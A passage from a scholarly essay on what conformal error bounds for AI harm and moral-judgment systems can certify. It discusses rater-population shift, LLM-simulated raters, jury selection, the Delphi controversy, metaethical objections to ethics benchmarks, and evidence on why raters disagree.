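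The new juries may account for only part of that 13.6 percent, because the comparison changed the model as well as the jury. Even when a ten-person panel resembled the dataset, the jury model predicted its average rating with a mean error of 0.27 points, against 0.41 for the standard classifier. A cleaner test would have used the jury model for both sides and changed only the jury's composition.

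Jury learning has no conformal guarantee. To add one, a company could have twelve real people who fit the description judge each calibration comment, and record the majority verdict. The bound would apply to the verdict of a newly drawn jury of the same composition on a new comment. Using the model's predicted verdicts as labels would be much cheaper, but the bound would then be on agreement with the model's predictions. Those predictions were off by 0.62 points on average for the moderators' jurors, compared with 1.05 for the standard classifier. An error of 0.62 is large because a rating of 1 already counts as toxic.

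### When the population changes

A guarantee for one population of raters has limited value for another. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, show that coverage can fall by at most the total variation distance between the calibration distribution and the new one. If only the raters change and the texts stay the same, that distance is the average, over texts, of the distance between the two rater distributions. For any one text, the fractions of the two populations whose answers are in the prediction set can't differ by more than that text's distance.

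Suppose a company calibrates for 90 percent aggregated coverage in one country and uses the same threshold in another. On four fifths of the texts, raters in both countries answer in the same proportions. On the remaining fifth, 30 percent of raters in the first country and 60 percent in the second say "harmful". The distance between the two countries' answers is 0.3 on those texts and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 on average, so coverage in the second country is at least 84 percent. Coverage falls by the full six points only if every set for those texts contains just "harmless". It stays the same for sets with both labels and rises for sets with just "harmful".

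Voted labels can change much more abruptly, because the majority answer flips only when opinion crosses one half. With large panels, it flips on every one of those texts, so the average distance between the voted labels is 0.2 and the guarantee drops to 70 percent. If the share had gone from 10 to 40 percent instead, neither the votes nor the voted coverage would have changed.

*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends this type of bound from coverage to any bounded loss. For a filter whose loss lies between 0 and 1, the same difference between countries could turn a certified 10 percent loss into 16 percent.

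Norms can also drift within one country. If the average distance grows by 0.02 a year, a guarantee can lose up to six percentage points of coverage in three years. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) offers a partial remedy by giving calibration examples different weights. Its bound on the lost coverage is a weighted sum of distances, so the bound shrinks if the old ratings that differ most from current opinion get little weight. However, this makes the threshold less stable, because it then depends mostly on fewer examples.

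A revised policy usually changes raters' judgments of a small group of texts by a large amount. Suppose a new rule bans a phrase that appears in 5 percent of texts, and the share of raters who call those texts harmful jumps from 10 to 90 percent. The average distance is only 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, so coverage is still at least 86 percent. But the prediction sets for the affected texts may leave out the answer that nine raters in ten would give. The company should have raters judge those texts again, even if the average effect is small.

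Moving to another country usually changes both the texts and the raters, so the distance between the two collections of texts has to be added to the average distance between the raters. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, propose a different bound that separates the two effects. They object that total variation cannot show how the gap changes at a given α. In the example above, the limit is six points whether the target is 80 or 99 percent, although sets built for 99 percent would usually contain both labels on disputed texts and lose much less coverage.

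Correia and Louizos say that estimating total variation distance directly is impractical, and they derive other bounds, one of which needs only unlabelled texts from the new setting. That bound helps when the texts change, but when different raters judge the same texts, the unlabelled data don't change, so it can't measure how far opinion has moved. Comparing vote shares from small panels exaggerates the distance, because those shares vary so much by chance. It is simpler to collect one rating per text from the new population on several hundred texts and calibrate again.

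### What simulated raters can stand in for

Because new ratings cost money, researchers might use an LLM to answer as the new population would. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for such substitutes. In the most encouraging work, researchers interviewed 1,000 people in depth and built an LLM imitation of each. The imitations reproduced people's survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. So if someone repeats 80 percent of her answers, her imitation matches about 68 percent of them. In a comparison with 156 published studies, LLMs reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, but they produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that were not significant in people.

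A company rarely has an in-depth interview with each rater and would more likely describe a person by age or gender. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, tested this kind of prompt by having GPT-5.2 rate how offensive a statement would be as a Reddit comment. They used its ratings to estimate the average human rating in each of three age groups, with a confidence interval that should contain that average 90 percent of the time. With a plain prompt, the interval contained it 11.7 percent of the time. Telling the model to answer as a member of the group raised this to 13.3 percent, and showing it labelled examples raised it to 53.3 percent. Methods that combined the model's ratings with a sample of human ones reached 95 percent.

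GPT-5.2 did far better on politeness than on offensiveness. Its average error on politeness with a plain prompt was 7.5 percentage points, compared with 6.4 for a standard method that added human ratings. Good results on one question are therefore weak evidence about another. Newer models may do better on offensiveness, but a company would need human ratings to find out. Generating more simulated ratings only narrows the interval around the wrong average.

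Simulated raters also tend to agree too much. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that LLM judges usually agree with each other more than people do, which can hide real disagreement about subjects such as hate speech. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, likewise finds that LLM judgments understate disagreement and that simulated personas are highly sensitive to the prompt and model. If simulated raters are unanimous on the 40 percent of texts where people split 70 to 30, and match people elsewhere, the average total variation distance is 0.12. Under the total variation bound, a certified 90 percent could then mean only 78 percent among people.

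*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) suggests that simulated discussion is no better a substitute for professional review. Two experts labelled conversational utterances separately and then resolved their disagreements. LLMs that debated the cases using the experts' original labels reached the same consensus 52.1 percent of the time, or 47.6 percent when they played expert personas. When the LLMs also had to supply the original labels, they disagreed on 110 utterances, and their debates reached the right consensus on only 21.8 percent of these. Changing the model affected the labels more than changing the persona did, so a company that identifies its judges only by persona may be omitting the more important information, which is the model it used.

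Simulated ratings are safer when used to guide where a system should be cautious. Chen and Li (2026), in *How Synthetic Labels Improve Conformal Prediction*, use them to learn a threshold that varies with the text. They take the average loss on a large pool of simulated ratings and correct it by the difference between human and simulated ratings on a smaller set of texts that have both. They then set the overall level with human labels held out from the earlier steps.

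Suppose that higher scores mean a worse fit, and the learned thresholds are 0.7 for a religious joke and 0.4 for an advertisement. If the human labels require a correction of 0.1, the final thresholds are 0.8 and 0.5. If both learned thresholds had been 0.2 higher, the correction would have been −0.1 and the final thresholds would have been the same. The guarantee holds even if the simulated labels are poor, because the last step uses only the human labels. On eight regression benchmarks, the method made coverage more even across inputs and produced smaller prediction sets. Chen and Li found similar gains with LLM ratings in a study of human ratings.

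Simulated ratings can also help decide which people to ask. Mehrotra and colleagues spent more of their human rating budget on the groups for which GPT-5.2 made the largest errors. For offensiveness, people over 50 supplied an average of 25.8 ratings instead of 21.6, which cut the error for that group from 5.6 to 5.2 percentage points. But the average error across age groups rose from 3.9 to 6.0 points, so this only makes sense for a company that cares most about the group that is hardest to predict.

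### Who chooses the judges

The main objection to the procedural view is that choosing the jury is itself a value judgment, so naming a jury only moves the value question. A company that wants a lenient filter can name lenient judges and truthfully report that its filter agrees with them. Gordon and colleagues concede that a practitioner who selects racist jurors will get a racist model. They also worry that companies could use a jury to avoid taking a position on policy and to escape blame for what they remove.

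The choice of judges affects the labels, but demographic quotas capture only a little of the difference. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people each rate the harmfulness of the same 150 mostly borderline prompts to an AI system. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Such traits explained only 2.3 percent of the variance in ratings, or 6.9 percent with their interactions, partly because most of the variation was between prompts. In Mehrotra and colleagues' offensiveness data, by contrast, men gave higher ratings than women. Two panels with identical quotas can therefore judge differently, so a company should disclose how it recruited its raters as well as who they were.

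The reply to the objection is that people can dispute a named jury. Gordon and colleagues want companies to publish the jury's composition and let anyone try out other juries. They compare the resulting disputes to a Batson challenge, in which one side in a US court case objects that the other removed jurors on impermissible grounds. The reply works well when a named jury is compared with the usual practice of taking a majority vote of unnamed crowd workers. That practice also depends on a choice of judges, but people outside the company can't contest the choice because they can't see it.

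A Batson challenge needs an opposing party and a judge who can uphold the objection, and a company that picks its own jury usually faces neither. A regulator or an elected body of users could fill that role, but somebody would have to choose its members too. Courts can stop this regress because the law sets who decides, and a company's terms of service don't have the same authority. Even without such a body, the company could publish the figures for several label rules side by side. A critic who thinks one juror's objection should be enough would then see 0.20 for the filter above, next to the company's 0.08.

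## The view that no panel can certify a value judgment

Publishing the figures for several label rules shows a critic how the filter performs under different ways of counting votes, but not whether the comments are harmful. According to the fifth view of the label, no panel could tell her that. A sceptic who holds this view accepts the theorems about conformal prediction and the record of who voted for what, but denies that together they certify anything about harm, wrongness or fairness.

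Several arguments lead to this view, and some support much stronger conclusions than others. Many came up in a dispute over a system called Delphi.

### The Delphi dispute

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, an online system that produced a moral judgment for any short description of an act. Liwei Jiang and colleagues presented it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). They trained it on 1.7 million judgments, mainly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States. Delphi labeled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

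Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that the Allen Institute for AI first described Delphi as a "moral machine". Users soon got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts from it. Within days the institute added a disclaimer to the website, and then a form with three boxes that users had to tick before asking anything.

A month after Delphi's release, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) objected to the whole project in *A Word on Machine Ethics*. They argue that a system that gives moral verdicts is normative, meaning that it makes claims about what people ought to do, whatever its makers intend. Jiang and colleagues had called Delphi a model of descriptive ethics, which records what people think. But Delphi answered "it's wrong", not "most of these crowdworkers would call it wrong". A system that returns one verdict has to override some of the conflicting judgments that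 a survey would keep as evidence of a real variety of views.

Talat and colleagues also call it a category error to average moral judgments the way one might average guesses of an ox's weight. In a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, the average guess came very close to the actual weight. Anyone who doubted it could weigh the ox, but there is no comparable way to check a moral judgment. In parts of Europe most people hold anti-Roma views, and a model trained on their judgments could inherit those views. Talat and colleagues add that moral opinion changes through open argument, so people need a way to contest a verdict. Delphi didn't provide one, and nobody was clearly accountable for its answers, since the crowdworkers had no control over how the model used their judgments.

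*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) is a later, more cautious account. It reports that Delphi matched the crowd's labels on 92.8 percent of unseen examples, against 79.5 percent for GPT-4, and describes Delphi's pervasive biases and limited cultural awareness. The researchers publish the judgments without necessarily endorsing them. They defend learning from examples partly because it leaves less room for their own moral commitments than writing rules would.

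Delphi's 92.8 percent accuracy is good evidence that it can predict the crowd's labels, though many of the questions were probably easy, because the model already reached 86.9 percent after training on a thousandth of the examples. Conformal prediction could return two verdicts in enough doubtful cases that its sets contained the crowd's label 95 percent of the time. That wouldn't answer Talat and colleagues, who object to what the labels stand for.

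### From "judged wrong" to "wrong"

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, make a similar objection to the Moral Machine experiment. This online game asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, for instance the young or the old, or lawful pedestrians or jaywalkers. The answers describe what people say they want. Concluding from them that the car ought to act accordingly derives an "ought" from an "is", an error that philosophers credit David Hume with identifying.

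Inferring "this act is wrong" from "most of the panel judge this act wrong" requires the premise that whatever most of the panel judge wrong is wrong. The panel can't establish that premise by voting on it, because the vote would only produce another majority opinion. The premise is also false of any panel that has changed its mind about the same act, unless the act itself changed from right to wrong.

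This argument is sound, but it shows only that a bound on disagreement with a panel does not entail a bound on moral error. The panel's judgments may still be useful evidence. A thermometer reading doesn't entail a temperature either, but people rely on thermometers because they can check them against each other and against the freezing point of water. It is harder to say what fixed point could be used to check moral judgments.

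### Contested concepts

The philosopher Walter Bryce Gallie introduced the term "essentially contested concepts" in 1956 for ideas such as art and social justice. People share and value the general idea but dispute what falls under it, and each side can give respectable reasons for its use. More facts or better definitions won't end such a dispute. LaCroix and Luccioni, in a 2022 draft, count ethics itself among these concepts.

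"Harmful" may also cover more than one idea. One rater may call a text harmful if it damages somebody's interests, and another if it would deeply offend people. A cruel cartoon of a dead politician offends thousands but may damage nobody's interests. A post listing a stranger's debts can ruin him, though it offends few readers. Raters who apply different ideas will disagree about both texts, even if each applies their own perfectly, and the pooled label then measures neither idea. A 5 percent bound on such labels limits departures from a mixture of the two ideas, and the mixture depends on which raters were working that day.

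*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) distinguishes a construct, an abstract idea such as fairness, from its operationalization, the procedure used to measure it. A dispute over which formula captures fairness is largely about modelling assumptions if people share an understanding of fairness, but about values if they don't. Jacobs and Wallach want people who disagree about values to do so openly instead of through competing formulas.

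Jacobs and Wallach want researchers to state which understanding of a construct they are measuring, as a more practical alternative to the refusal, in some research traditions, to measure a construct until everyone agrees on what it means. A certificate can meet this requirement if it defines harm, for example as damage to somebody's interests, but not if it leaves "harmful" undefined. Disagreement about what harm means therefore rules out fewer certificates than the sceptic claims. But a person who thinks of harm as offence learns nothing about harm in that sense from a certificate that covers damage to interests.

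### Benchmarks that presuppose an answer key

LaCroix and Luccioni draw a much stronger conclusion, that nobody can build a benchmark for ethics. Part of their argument concerns moral dilemmas. In one famous pair, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander intervenes. In the first case, the bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the second, the bystander can stop it by pushing a heavy person off a footbridge. Certain forms of utilitarianism recommend acting in both cases, while a Kantian would at least forbid the push. Philosophers use such dilemmas to expose the tension between theories, so they have no right answer by design. The title of *A Category Mistake* (Blog of the APA, 2022) refers to the mistake of scoring a machine on them.

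The rest of the case comes from metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims are. Moral realists hold that these claims report facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. Non-cognitivists deny that moral claims can be true or false, and one group of them, the emotivists, take "that's wrong" to express an attitude. Error theorists hold that moral claims are meant to state facts but are all false. In the version published in 2025, LaCroix and Luccioni say that a benchmark of moral correctness assumes that realism is true and that the benchmark's makers have access to the moral facts, and that the makers usually defend neither assumption.

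The meaning of a 5 percent error rate depends on the metaethical theory. An emotivist could only read it as how often the system departs from people's attitudes. An error theorist holds that every moral verdict is false, so a system that calls acts right or wrong is in error 100 percent of the time, however closely it matches the panel.

LaCroix and Luccioni are right that realism needs a defence, but it may be true even without one. They also argue that, even if it is true, no dataset can include all of the world's endless rare situations. This objection applies only partly to conformal methods, because exchangeability doesn't require the calibration set to contain every situation. But the bound holds only on average, so the errors may fall on the rare cases, and in ethics those may be the cases where a mistake is most serious.

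*CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that does not rely on moral facts. It collects 90 dilemmas and uses four rankings of moral rules. The correct action is the one that best satisfies whichever ranking is being applied. No human raters take part, and the researchers endorse none of the rankings. In the footbridge dilemma, pushing the person off is correct if the top rule is to minimise the number of people harmed, but an error if the top rule forbids direct physical harm to a human.

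In their scoring, each rule outweighs all the rules below it combined. With three rules and the simplest setting, the weights are 4, 2 and 1. An action that satisfies only the top rule scores 4/7, and one that breaks it but satisfies the other two scores 3/7.

Singh and colleagues tested ten small and medium-sized LLMs. Even with the ranking in the prompt, the models' most probable action was wrong in 14.0 to 27.4 percent of combinations of dilemma and ranking. All ten diverted the trolley in over 90 percent of runs, but nine mostly refused to push the person, even under rankings that required it. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain, because models reportedly switched from a wrong action to the right one in about half of the combinations once they saw the ranking, yet their average scores rose by only 0.013 to 0.050 on a scale from 0 to 1.

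On these figures, none of the ten models could meet a 5 percent error bound while answering every dilemma. Meeting that bound would show that a model obeys a stated ranking on dilemmas like these, not that the ranking is right, and the researchers don't claim otherwise.

### Labels that measure something else

A label may also fail to measure what its name suggests, a problem unrelated to metaethics. Jacobs and Wallach discuss this under construct validity, the social science term for how well a measurement captures the intended idea. For example, models in US healthcare selected patients for extra care by predicting their future costs, on the assumption that costs reflect needs. But patients with less access to care cost less, however ill they are. Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different past costs, and only 18 percent of the patients one model selected were Black.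 A conformal interval around the predictions could cover the true costs exactly 95 percent of the time without helping the patients the model passed over.

Jacobs and Wallach describe several checks, most of which also apply to harm labels. Researchers can check whether the labels cover every kind of harm in the definition, whether they partly track something else, such as swearing or dialect, and whether they predict the expected consequences of harm, such as targets leaving the site. They can also compare the labels with another measure of harm, but only if someone has validated that measure. Two toxicity classifiers trained on labels from the same crowd will agree with each other and share the crowd's blind spots. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* applies the same framework to LLM judges.

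Delphi used "bad" for much more than immorality. Talat and colleagues note that it called drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad", though this is unwise but hardly immoral. Another of its outputs was that Mormons should not drink coffee, which is a religious rule. Jiang and colleagues included such judgments deliberately, citing work in moral psychology that finds no coherent line between moral and conventional norms. That choice is defensible, but it means the 92.8 percent measures agreement about manners and prudence as well as right and wrong.

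For Jacobs and Wallach, validity is always a matter of degree. They ask a company for evidence about its labels and accept that the evidence might be good, which makes their argument the least sceptical of the four. It is also the most practical, since a company can run most of these checks without first settling what morality is.

### Realist, constructivist and pragmatist replies

A moral realist can accept the gap between "judged wrong" and "wrong" and treat the panel's verdicts as fallible evidence. The bound limits how often the system disagrees with the panel, but she also needs to know how often the panel is wrong. Suppose the system's yes/no verdicts differ from the panel's on 5 percent of texts, and the panel is wrong on 10 percent. The system could then be wrong on anywhere from 5 percent of texts, if every disagreement corrects a panel error, to 15 percent, if every disagreement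 adds a new one. Calibration can lower the disagreement rate as far as the company likes, but it doesn't change the panel's error rate.

The realist can't check the panel's judgments against known correct answers, so has to rely on indirect evidence about its mistakes, such as whether people still make the same judgment when they have better information, more time to think and no personal stake. That evidence is strong for gratuitous cruelty, where it would be unreasonable to doubt the panel, but weakest on disputed cases, where people would most like the panel's judgment to be certified.

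Constructivists hold that the right answer is whatever a suitable procedure would produce, so there is no further fact for the procedure to miss. This is a stronger claim than the procedural reading of the bound, under which the bound guarantees only agreement with named judges. Jiang and colleagues draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to find the patterns in many people's judgments of particular cases. He later added that principles of justice must also correct those judgments, in a process of mutual adjustment called reflective equilibrium. If constructivism is true and such a process set the labels, the panel would be right by definition, and a 5 percent bound would limit moral error.

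This is the most ambitious reply, and existing labels fall far short of supporting it. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi doesn't complete the process, because it learns only from judgments of cases. No serious constructivist would accept a quick majority vote of three crowdworkers as a suitable procedure. Reflective equilibrium would also create a technical problem. If the calibration cases help shape the principles, and the company then applies the finished principles to new cases, the old and new labels come from different processes and are no longer exchangeable. The company would have to settle the principles on a separate batch of cases first.

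The pragmatist wants to know what the system will do and leaves others to judge its moral standing. Singh and colleagues come close to this position when they propose "moral controllability", the ability to steer a model by explicit moral instructions. Talat and colleagues make a related point about seat belts, which protect people although they have no understanding of ethics. For the pragmatist, a bound is useful if somebody can plan around it. But a filter can enforce a bad rule very predictably, so the pragmatist still depends on someone else to choose the rule. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that deployed systems would still need outside safety policies and governance.

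### Harmfulness under a written policy

Suppose a site bans posts that reveal a private person's home address without consent, and certifies that its filter disagrees with the policy team's careful ruling on at most 5 percent of posts. None of the four arguments is a strong objection here. The site isn't deriving an "ought" from a vote, since its rule already specifies what it will remove. The rule sets one understanding of harm, and the team's rulings provide an answer key that doesn't depend on moral facts. Construct validity still matters, because hurried raters may flag every address, including a shop's. The site can test for that by having the team review a sample.

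The bound is true if its assumptions hold, and it is useful, for example, for estimating how many decisions the team would reverse on review. It is compatible with all three replies because it is not a claim about morality. It becomes less useful the more the policy relies on words like "degrading", because it then concerns this team's reading of a contested term. If the site advertises that it makes the wrong decision about harmful posts at most 5 percent of the time, it is making a different claim, because the policy may omit some harms.

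### A verdict on a personal dilemma

A man promised his mother that she would never have to live in a care home, but he can no longer look after her. He asks a chatbot whether he may break the promise. The chatbot's maker certifies that its verdicts on such questions differ from the majority view of a panel at most 5 percent of the time.

This can be true as a statement about the panel, and a sociologist might find it useful. But every argument against it applies when it is used to guide the man. The panel's opinion doesn't settle what he ought to do. People who fully understand the words "loyalty" and "kindness" can still mean different things by them. The question may have no single right answer. The label may also record what sounds respectable in a two-line description, while the man is in the actual situation and knows his mother. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people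 resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper.

The realist can offer him the panel's verdict as one more opinion, of unknown reliability. The constructivist would want him to work through the reasons, which a bare verdict doesn't let him do. The pragmatist can have the chatbot follow a ranking, such as promises before personal hardship, but the man is struggling to choose that ranking. If the maker tells him that the chatbot's advice is morally wrong at most 5 percent of the time, the claim isn't useful, and nobody has grounds to call it true.

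### The political evenness of a summary

A news service might want to certify that at most 5 percent of its machine-written summaries are politically slanted. A summary of a dispute over rent control might count as politically balanced because it gives each side the same number of words, because supporters of each side recognise their own case in it, or because it gives claims the weight that the evidence supports. These standards conflict. If most economists reject one side's main factual claim, a summary that follows the evidence will probably give the two sides unequal space, and a summary that pleases both sides may mislead its readers.

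Evenness therefore fits Gallie's description better than the other cases do. The certificate "at most 5 percent are slanted" is neither true nor useful until the service says which standard it means, after which the bound can be true. A bound on how often most supporters of either side call a summary unfair would be useful to a service that wants to keep readers on both sides. It would be much less useful to a reader who wants to know whether the summary got the dispute right.

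Construct validity needs particular attention here because raters may call a summary slanted when they merely dislike what it reports. The service can test for this by writing pairs of summaries that differ only in which party holds which position. If the ratings change when the parties are swapped, the labels partly measure party loyalty. A realist about evidence can also check the factual claims, and counting offended readers is no substitute for that check. Constructivists could ask supporters of both sides to agree on a standard before they see any summaries. Pragmatists may settle for a fixed rule about word counts, which is easy to audit, but a bad summary can easily satisfy it.

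### The authority of a precise number

Sceptics also worry about how people outside research interpret these scores. LaCroix and Luccioni warn that a high score on an ethics benchmark can lead people to place "unearned trust" in a system, and they note that companies profit when customers believe a product has moral principles. Discover's headline *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* is a small example. It calls the AI ethical because its answers matched crowd labels, and it calls the test items dilemmas when many were everyday situations. The article itself does ask what the correct response of a moral machine would be.

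People are more likely to misread a conformal bound this way than an ordinary accuracy score, because the bound comes with a proof. They can also easily mistake the number for a finding, although the company chooses it. With enough data, a company can replace a 5 percent bound with a 1 percent bound on the same labels, usually by returning larger sets or blocking more texts. The new bound looks five times as trustworthy, but the labels are no better than before.

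The danger of claiming moral authority is real, but dropping the numbers would not remove it. A company that says "Our assistant shares human values" also claims moral authority, and nobody can test that claim. An outsider can at least find a figure wrong if the company states its panel, question and label rule. The problem comes when the company shortens the sentence for an advertisement, because it cuts the panel and the label rule first.

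## Whether disagreement about harm and morality is error, vagueness or a difference in values

The five views of the label differ partly over why raters disagree, which is a question of fact. Suppose that 40 of 100 raters call a joke harmful, 60 call it harmless, and a filter lets it through. If the 40 made a mistake, the filter's loss is 0, and if the 60 did, it is 1. If "harmful" is too vague to settle the case and either answer is reasonable, the label should contain both answers and the loss is 0. If the two groups have different values and stand by their verdicts, the expected loss is 0.4 for a randomly drawn rater, or the loss is whatever a named panel decides. Error is therefore a reason to correct labels, vagueness is a reason to use set labels, and lasting differences in values are a reason to calibrate to a rater distribution or a named population. The sceptic's objections are strongest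 where values differ.

All three causes can contribute to disagreement about the same text. Of the 40 raters who called the joke harmful, ten may have misread it, fifteen may have thought both answers reasonable, and fifteen may be sure of their verdict. Any other mixture would give the same vote count, so researchers need further evidence to tell the causes apart. They can ask the same rater again later, have raters discuss the case or use a clearer rubric, check whether raters' traits predict their verdicts, or add raters and see where the vote share settles. The table shows roughly what to expect from each test and lists careless slips and missing knowledge as separate kinds of error.

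| Test | Careless slip | Missing knowledge | Vagueness | Difference in values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rater, asked later | Verdict often changes | Verdict stays | Verdict may change | Verdict stays |
| Discussion or clearer rubric | Split disappears | Split disappears once someone supplies the fact | Clearer rubric shrinks the split | Split remains |
| Raters' traits | Predict little | May predict verdicts | Predict little | Often predict verdicts |
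| More raters | Majority becomes right | Majority may stay wrong | Shares depend on how raters choose between acceptable answers | Shares depend on the population |

Missing knowledge is easy to mistake for a difference in values, because only discussion reliably tells them apart.

### Asking the same rater again

If raters disagreed only because they slipped at random, and all slipped equally often, one rater asked the same question twice would contradict herself as often as two raters contradict each other. With a 20 percent chance of a slip, both rates would be 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32 percent. If she contradicts herself much less often than two raters contradict each other, most of the disagreement must have a lasting cause.

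Researchers seldom run this test on harm labels. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) recommends checking whether raters are consistent with themselves, but its authors knew of no earlier hate-speech project that had done so.

The nearest figure comes from everyday moral disputes. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, used 135 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. In a preregistered experiment, 2,159 participants each judged two dilemmas, stated their confidence, and then judged each one again. Before judging a dilemma again, the control group did a neutral task about its topic. In that group, 5.3 percent of judgments weakened, meaning that the participant changed the verdict or became less confident, so at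 most 5.3 percent of verdicts were reversed.

People on the forum disagreed with each other far more often. On 105 of the 135 dilemmas, the minority side had between 30 and 50 percent of the verdicts, so two randomly chosen verdicts on the same dilemma would conflict at least 42 percent of the time. Momentary slips can't explain a gap that large.

However, the second question came within minutes of the first, when participants could still remember their answer. Some in the control group complained about having to repeat a judgment without any new information. A gap of several weeks would probably produce more reversals. A rater may also give the same wrong answer each time. Someone who doesn't know what 88 means to neo-Nazis will pass the same message every time, and someone who finds both answers acceptable may tick the first box out of habit.

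### Discussion and clearer rubrics

Chen and colleagues also tested whether people change their minds when they learn that others disagree. One group saw how the forum had split on each dilemma, but none of the arguments. In this group 15.9 percent of judgments weakened, three times the control rate. The rate was 27.3 percent among participants in the minority and 7.9 percent among those in the majority. Nearly three quarters of the minority judgments did not weaken, which is hard to explain if those participants had simply made mistakes.

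Some participants did shift their judgments, but that is weak evidence that they had been wrong. Another group saw only how certain each side was. When the other side was more certain, 18.5 percent of judgments weakened, compared with 5.3 percent when the participant's own side was at least as certain. Since other people's confidence contains no information about the quarrel itself, raters who reach agreement in a meeting may partly be deferring to whoever sounds most certain.

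Raters can also discuss their reasons. In *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), pairs of trained annotators labelled the same posts independently, 100 a day for four days, and gave each other feedback after each round. Average agreement rose from 68.75 to 93 percent, so more than three quarters of the disagreement disappeared.

This is the best evidence that much disagreement about hate speech is resolvable, but it has two weaknesses. Hateful posts were rare, which inflates raw agreement. As the study notes, an annotator who misses the only hateful post in a batch of 100 still agrees with a perfect colleague on the other 99. Agreement could also have risen because the annotators learned to flag fewer posts. The study shows that they came to apply a common standard, which they could do without changing their private opinions.

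A clearer rubric produced a smaller gain in *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020), a pilot study with 24 raters who worked alone. One group decided whether comments were hate speech under the definition in the Maltese Criminal Code. The other answered narrower questions, such as whether the comment was negative, whether it targeted a minority, and whether it contained a suggestion or a threat. The researchers then used their own rule to turn those answers into a yes/no label. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.54 for the first group and 0.69 for the second, so the gap to perfect agreement was about a third smaller. Part of the gain comes from the researchers' rule, which decided for the raters whether their answers amounted to hate speech. Raters who thought the rule was too narrow had no way to say so.

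Other teams have been less successful at resolving disagreement. Annotators for a 2020 competition on detecting hate speech met online at least twice for each language to discuss the guidelines and borderline cases, but they often still disagreed, according to *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (2021). The organisers attribute this to the nature of hate speech. They base this on their impression from running the project, not on an experiment, and a better rubric might have resolved some of the cases.

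Differences in training can also be mistaken for differences in values when a team changes. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators judged whether stigma was present and were unanimous on 62 percent of items. In the next round, a newcomer worked with two returning annotators, and agreement fell to 39 percent. The newcomer flagged 66.7 percent of the items, while the other two flagged 30.0 and 24.7 percent.

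The newcomer was clearly less tolerant, but that explains only part of the drop. If all three had ranked the items in the same order and differed only in how bad an item had to be before they flagged it, they would all have flagged 24.7 percent of the items and all passed 33.3 percent, agreeing on 58 percent. The remaining 19 points must come from differences over which items were worse, or from slips. It is unclear from the labels whether the newcomer needed more training or had a broader idea of stigma. To find out, the researchers could have the annotators explain their verdicts to each other, then have each one privately rate the same items again some weeks later. If an annotator changed a verdict in the meeting and changed it back in private, the first change was probably deference.

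### Raters' traits and the content of the text

The benchmark by Li and colleagues is the most detailed test of whether raters' traits predict their judgments of harm. They began with 5,692 prompts to an AI system and had an LLM write eleven versions of each, from harmless to clearly harmful. They selected 150 of these versions, mostly from the middle of the range. One hundred raters in the United States scored every selected prompt, giving 15,000 ratings. The scale ran from 0, for a question about the weather, to 100, for a request for help with child trafficking. The raters also answered questions about their background, values, empathy and familiarity with AI.

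The raters' traits explained only 2.3 percent of the variance in the ratings, while features of the prompts explained 27.3 percent. Raters gave higher scores to prompts involving child harm, self-harm or crime, and lower scores to those involving psychological or social harm. Models that combined traits with prompt features explained about 30 percent.

Values could matter more than the small figure for traits suggests, because a group that rates some prompts higher than other people do, and other prompts lower, can have the same average score as everyone else. Li and colleagues found small effects of this kind, with raters who leaned towards authority and power more sensitive to sexual content than others but less sensitive to child harm. Demographic categories are also a crude guide to what a person values.

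A trait effect can reflect knowledge as well as values. People who had seen more abuse online gave higher harm ratings. They may care more about such harm or recognise dangers that others miss, and a regression can't distinguish these explanations.

Predictions for individual raters provide better evidence that the differences are systematic. Li and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 a person's ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict that person's ratings of the other 50. The average error was 19.6 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 25.4 when the model saw the group's mean ratings instead and 26.3 when it saw no ratings. Random slips in a person's ratings could not have made their other ratings easier to predict.

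Still, a person's habits with the scale are as predictable as her values. If she never gives a rating above 70, a model can learn that from her ratings without learning anything about what she finds wrong. When GPT-4.1 was given a written summary of the rater's values instead of her ratings, its error was 23.3 points, compared with 26.0 for a summary based on the group's means. That improvement was less than half of what the ratings themselves gave. Either the summary left out much of what the person values, or much of what makes her ratings personal does not come from her values.

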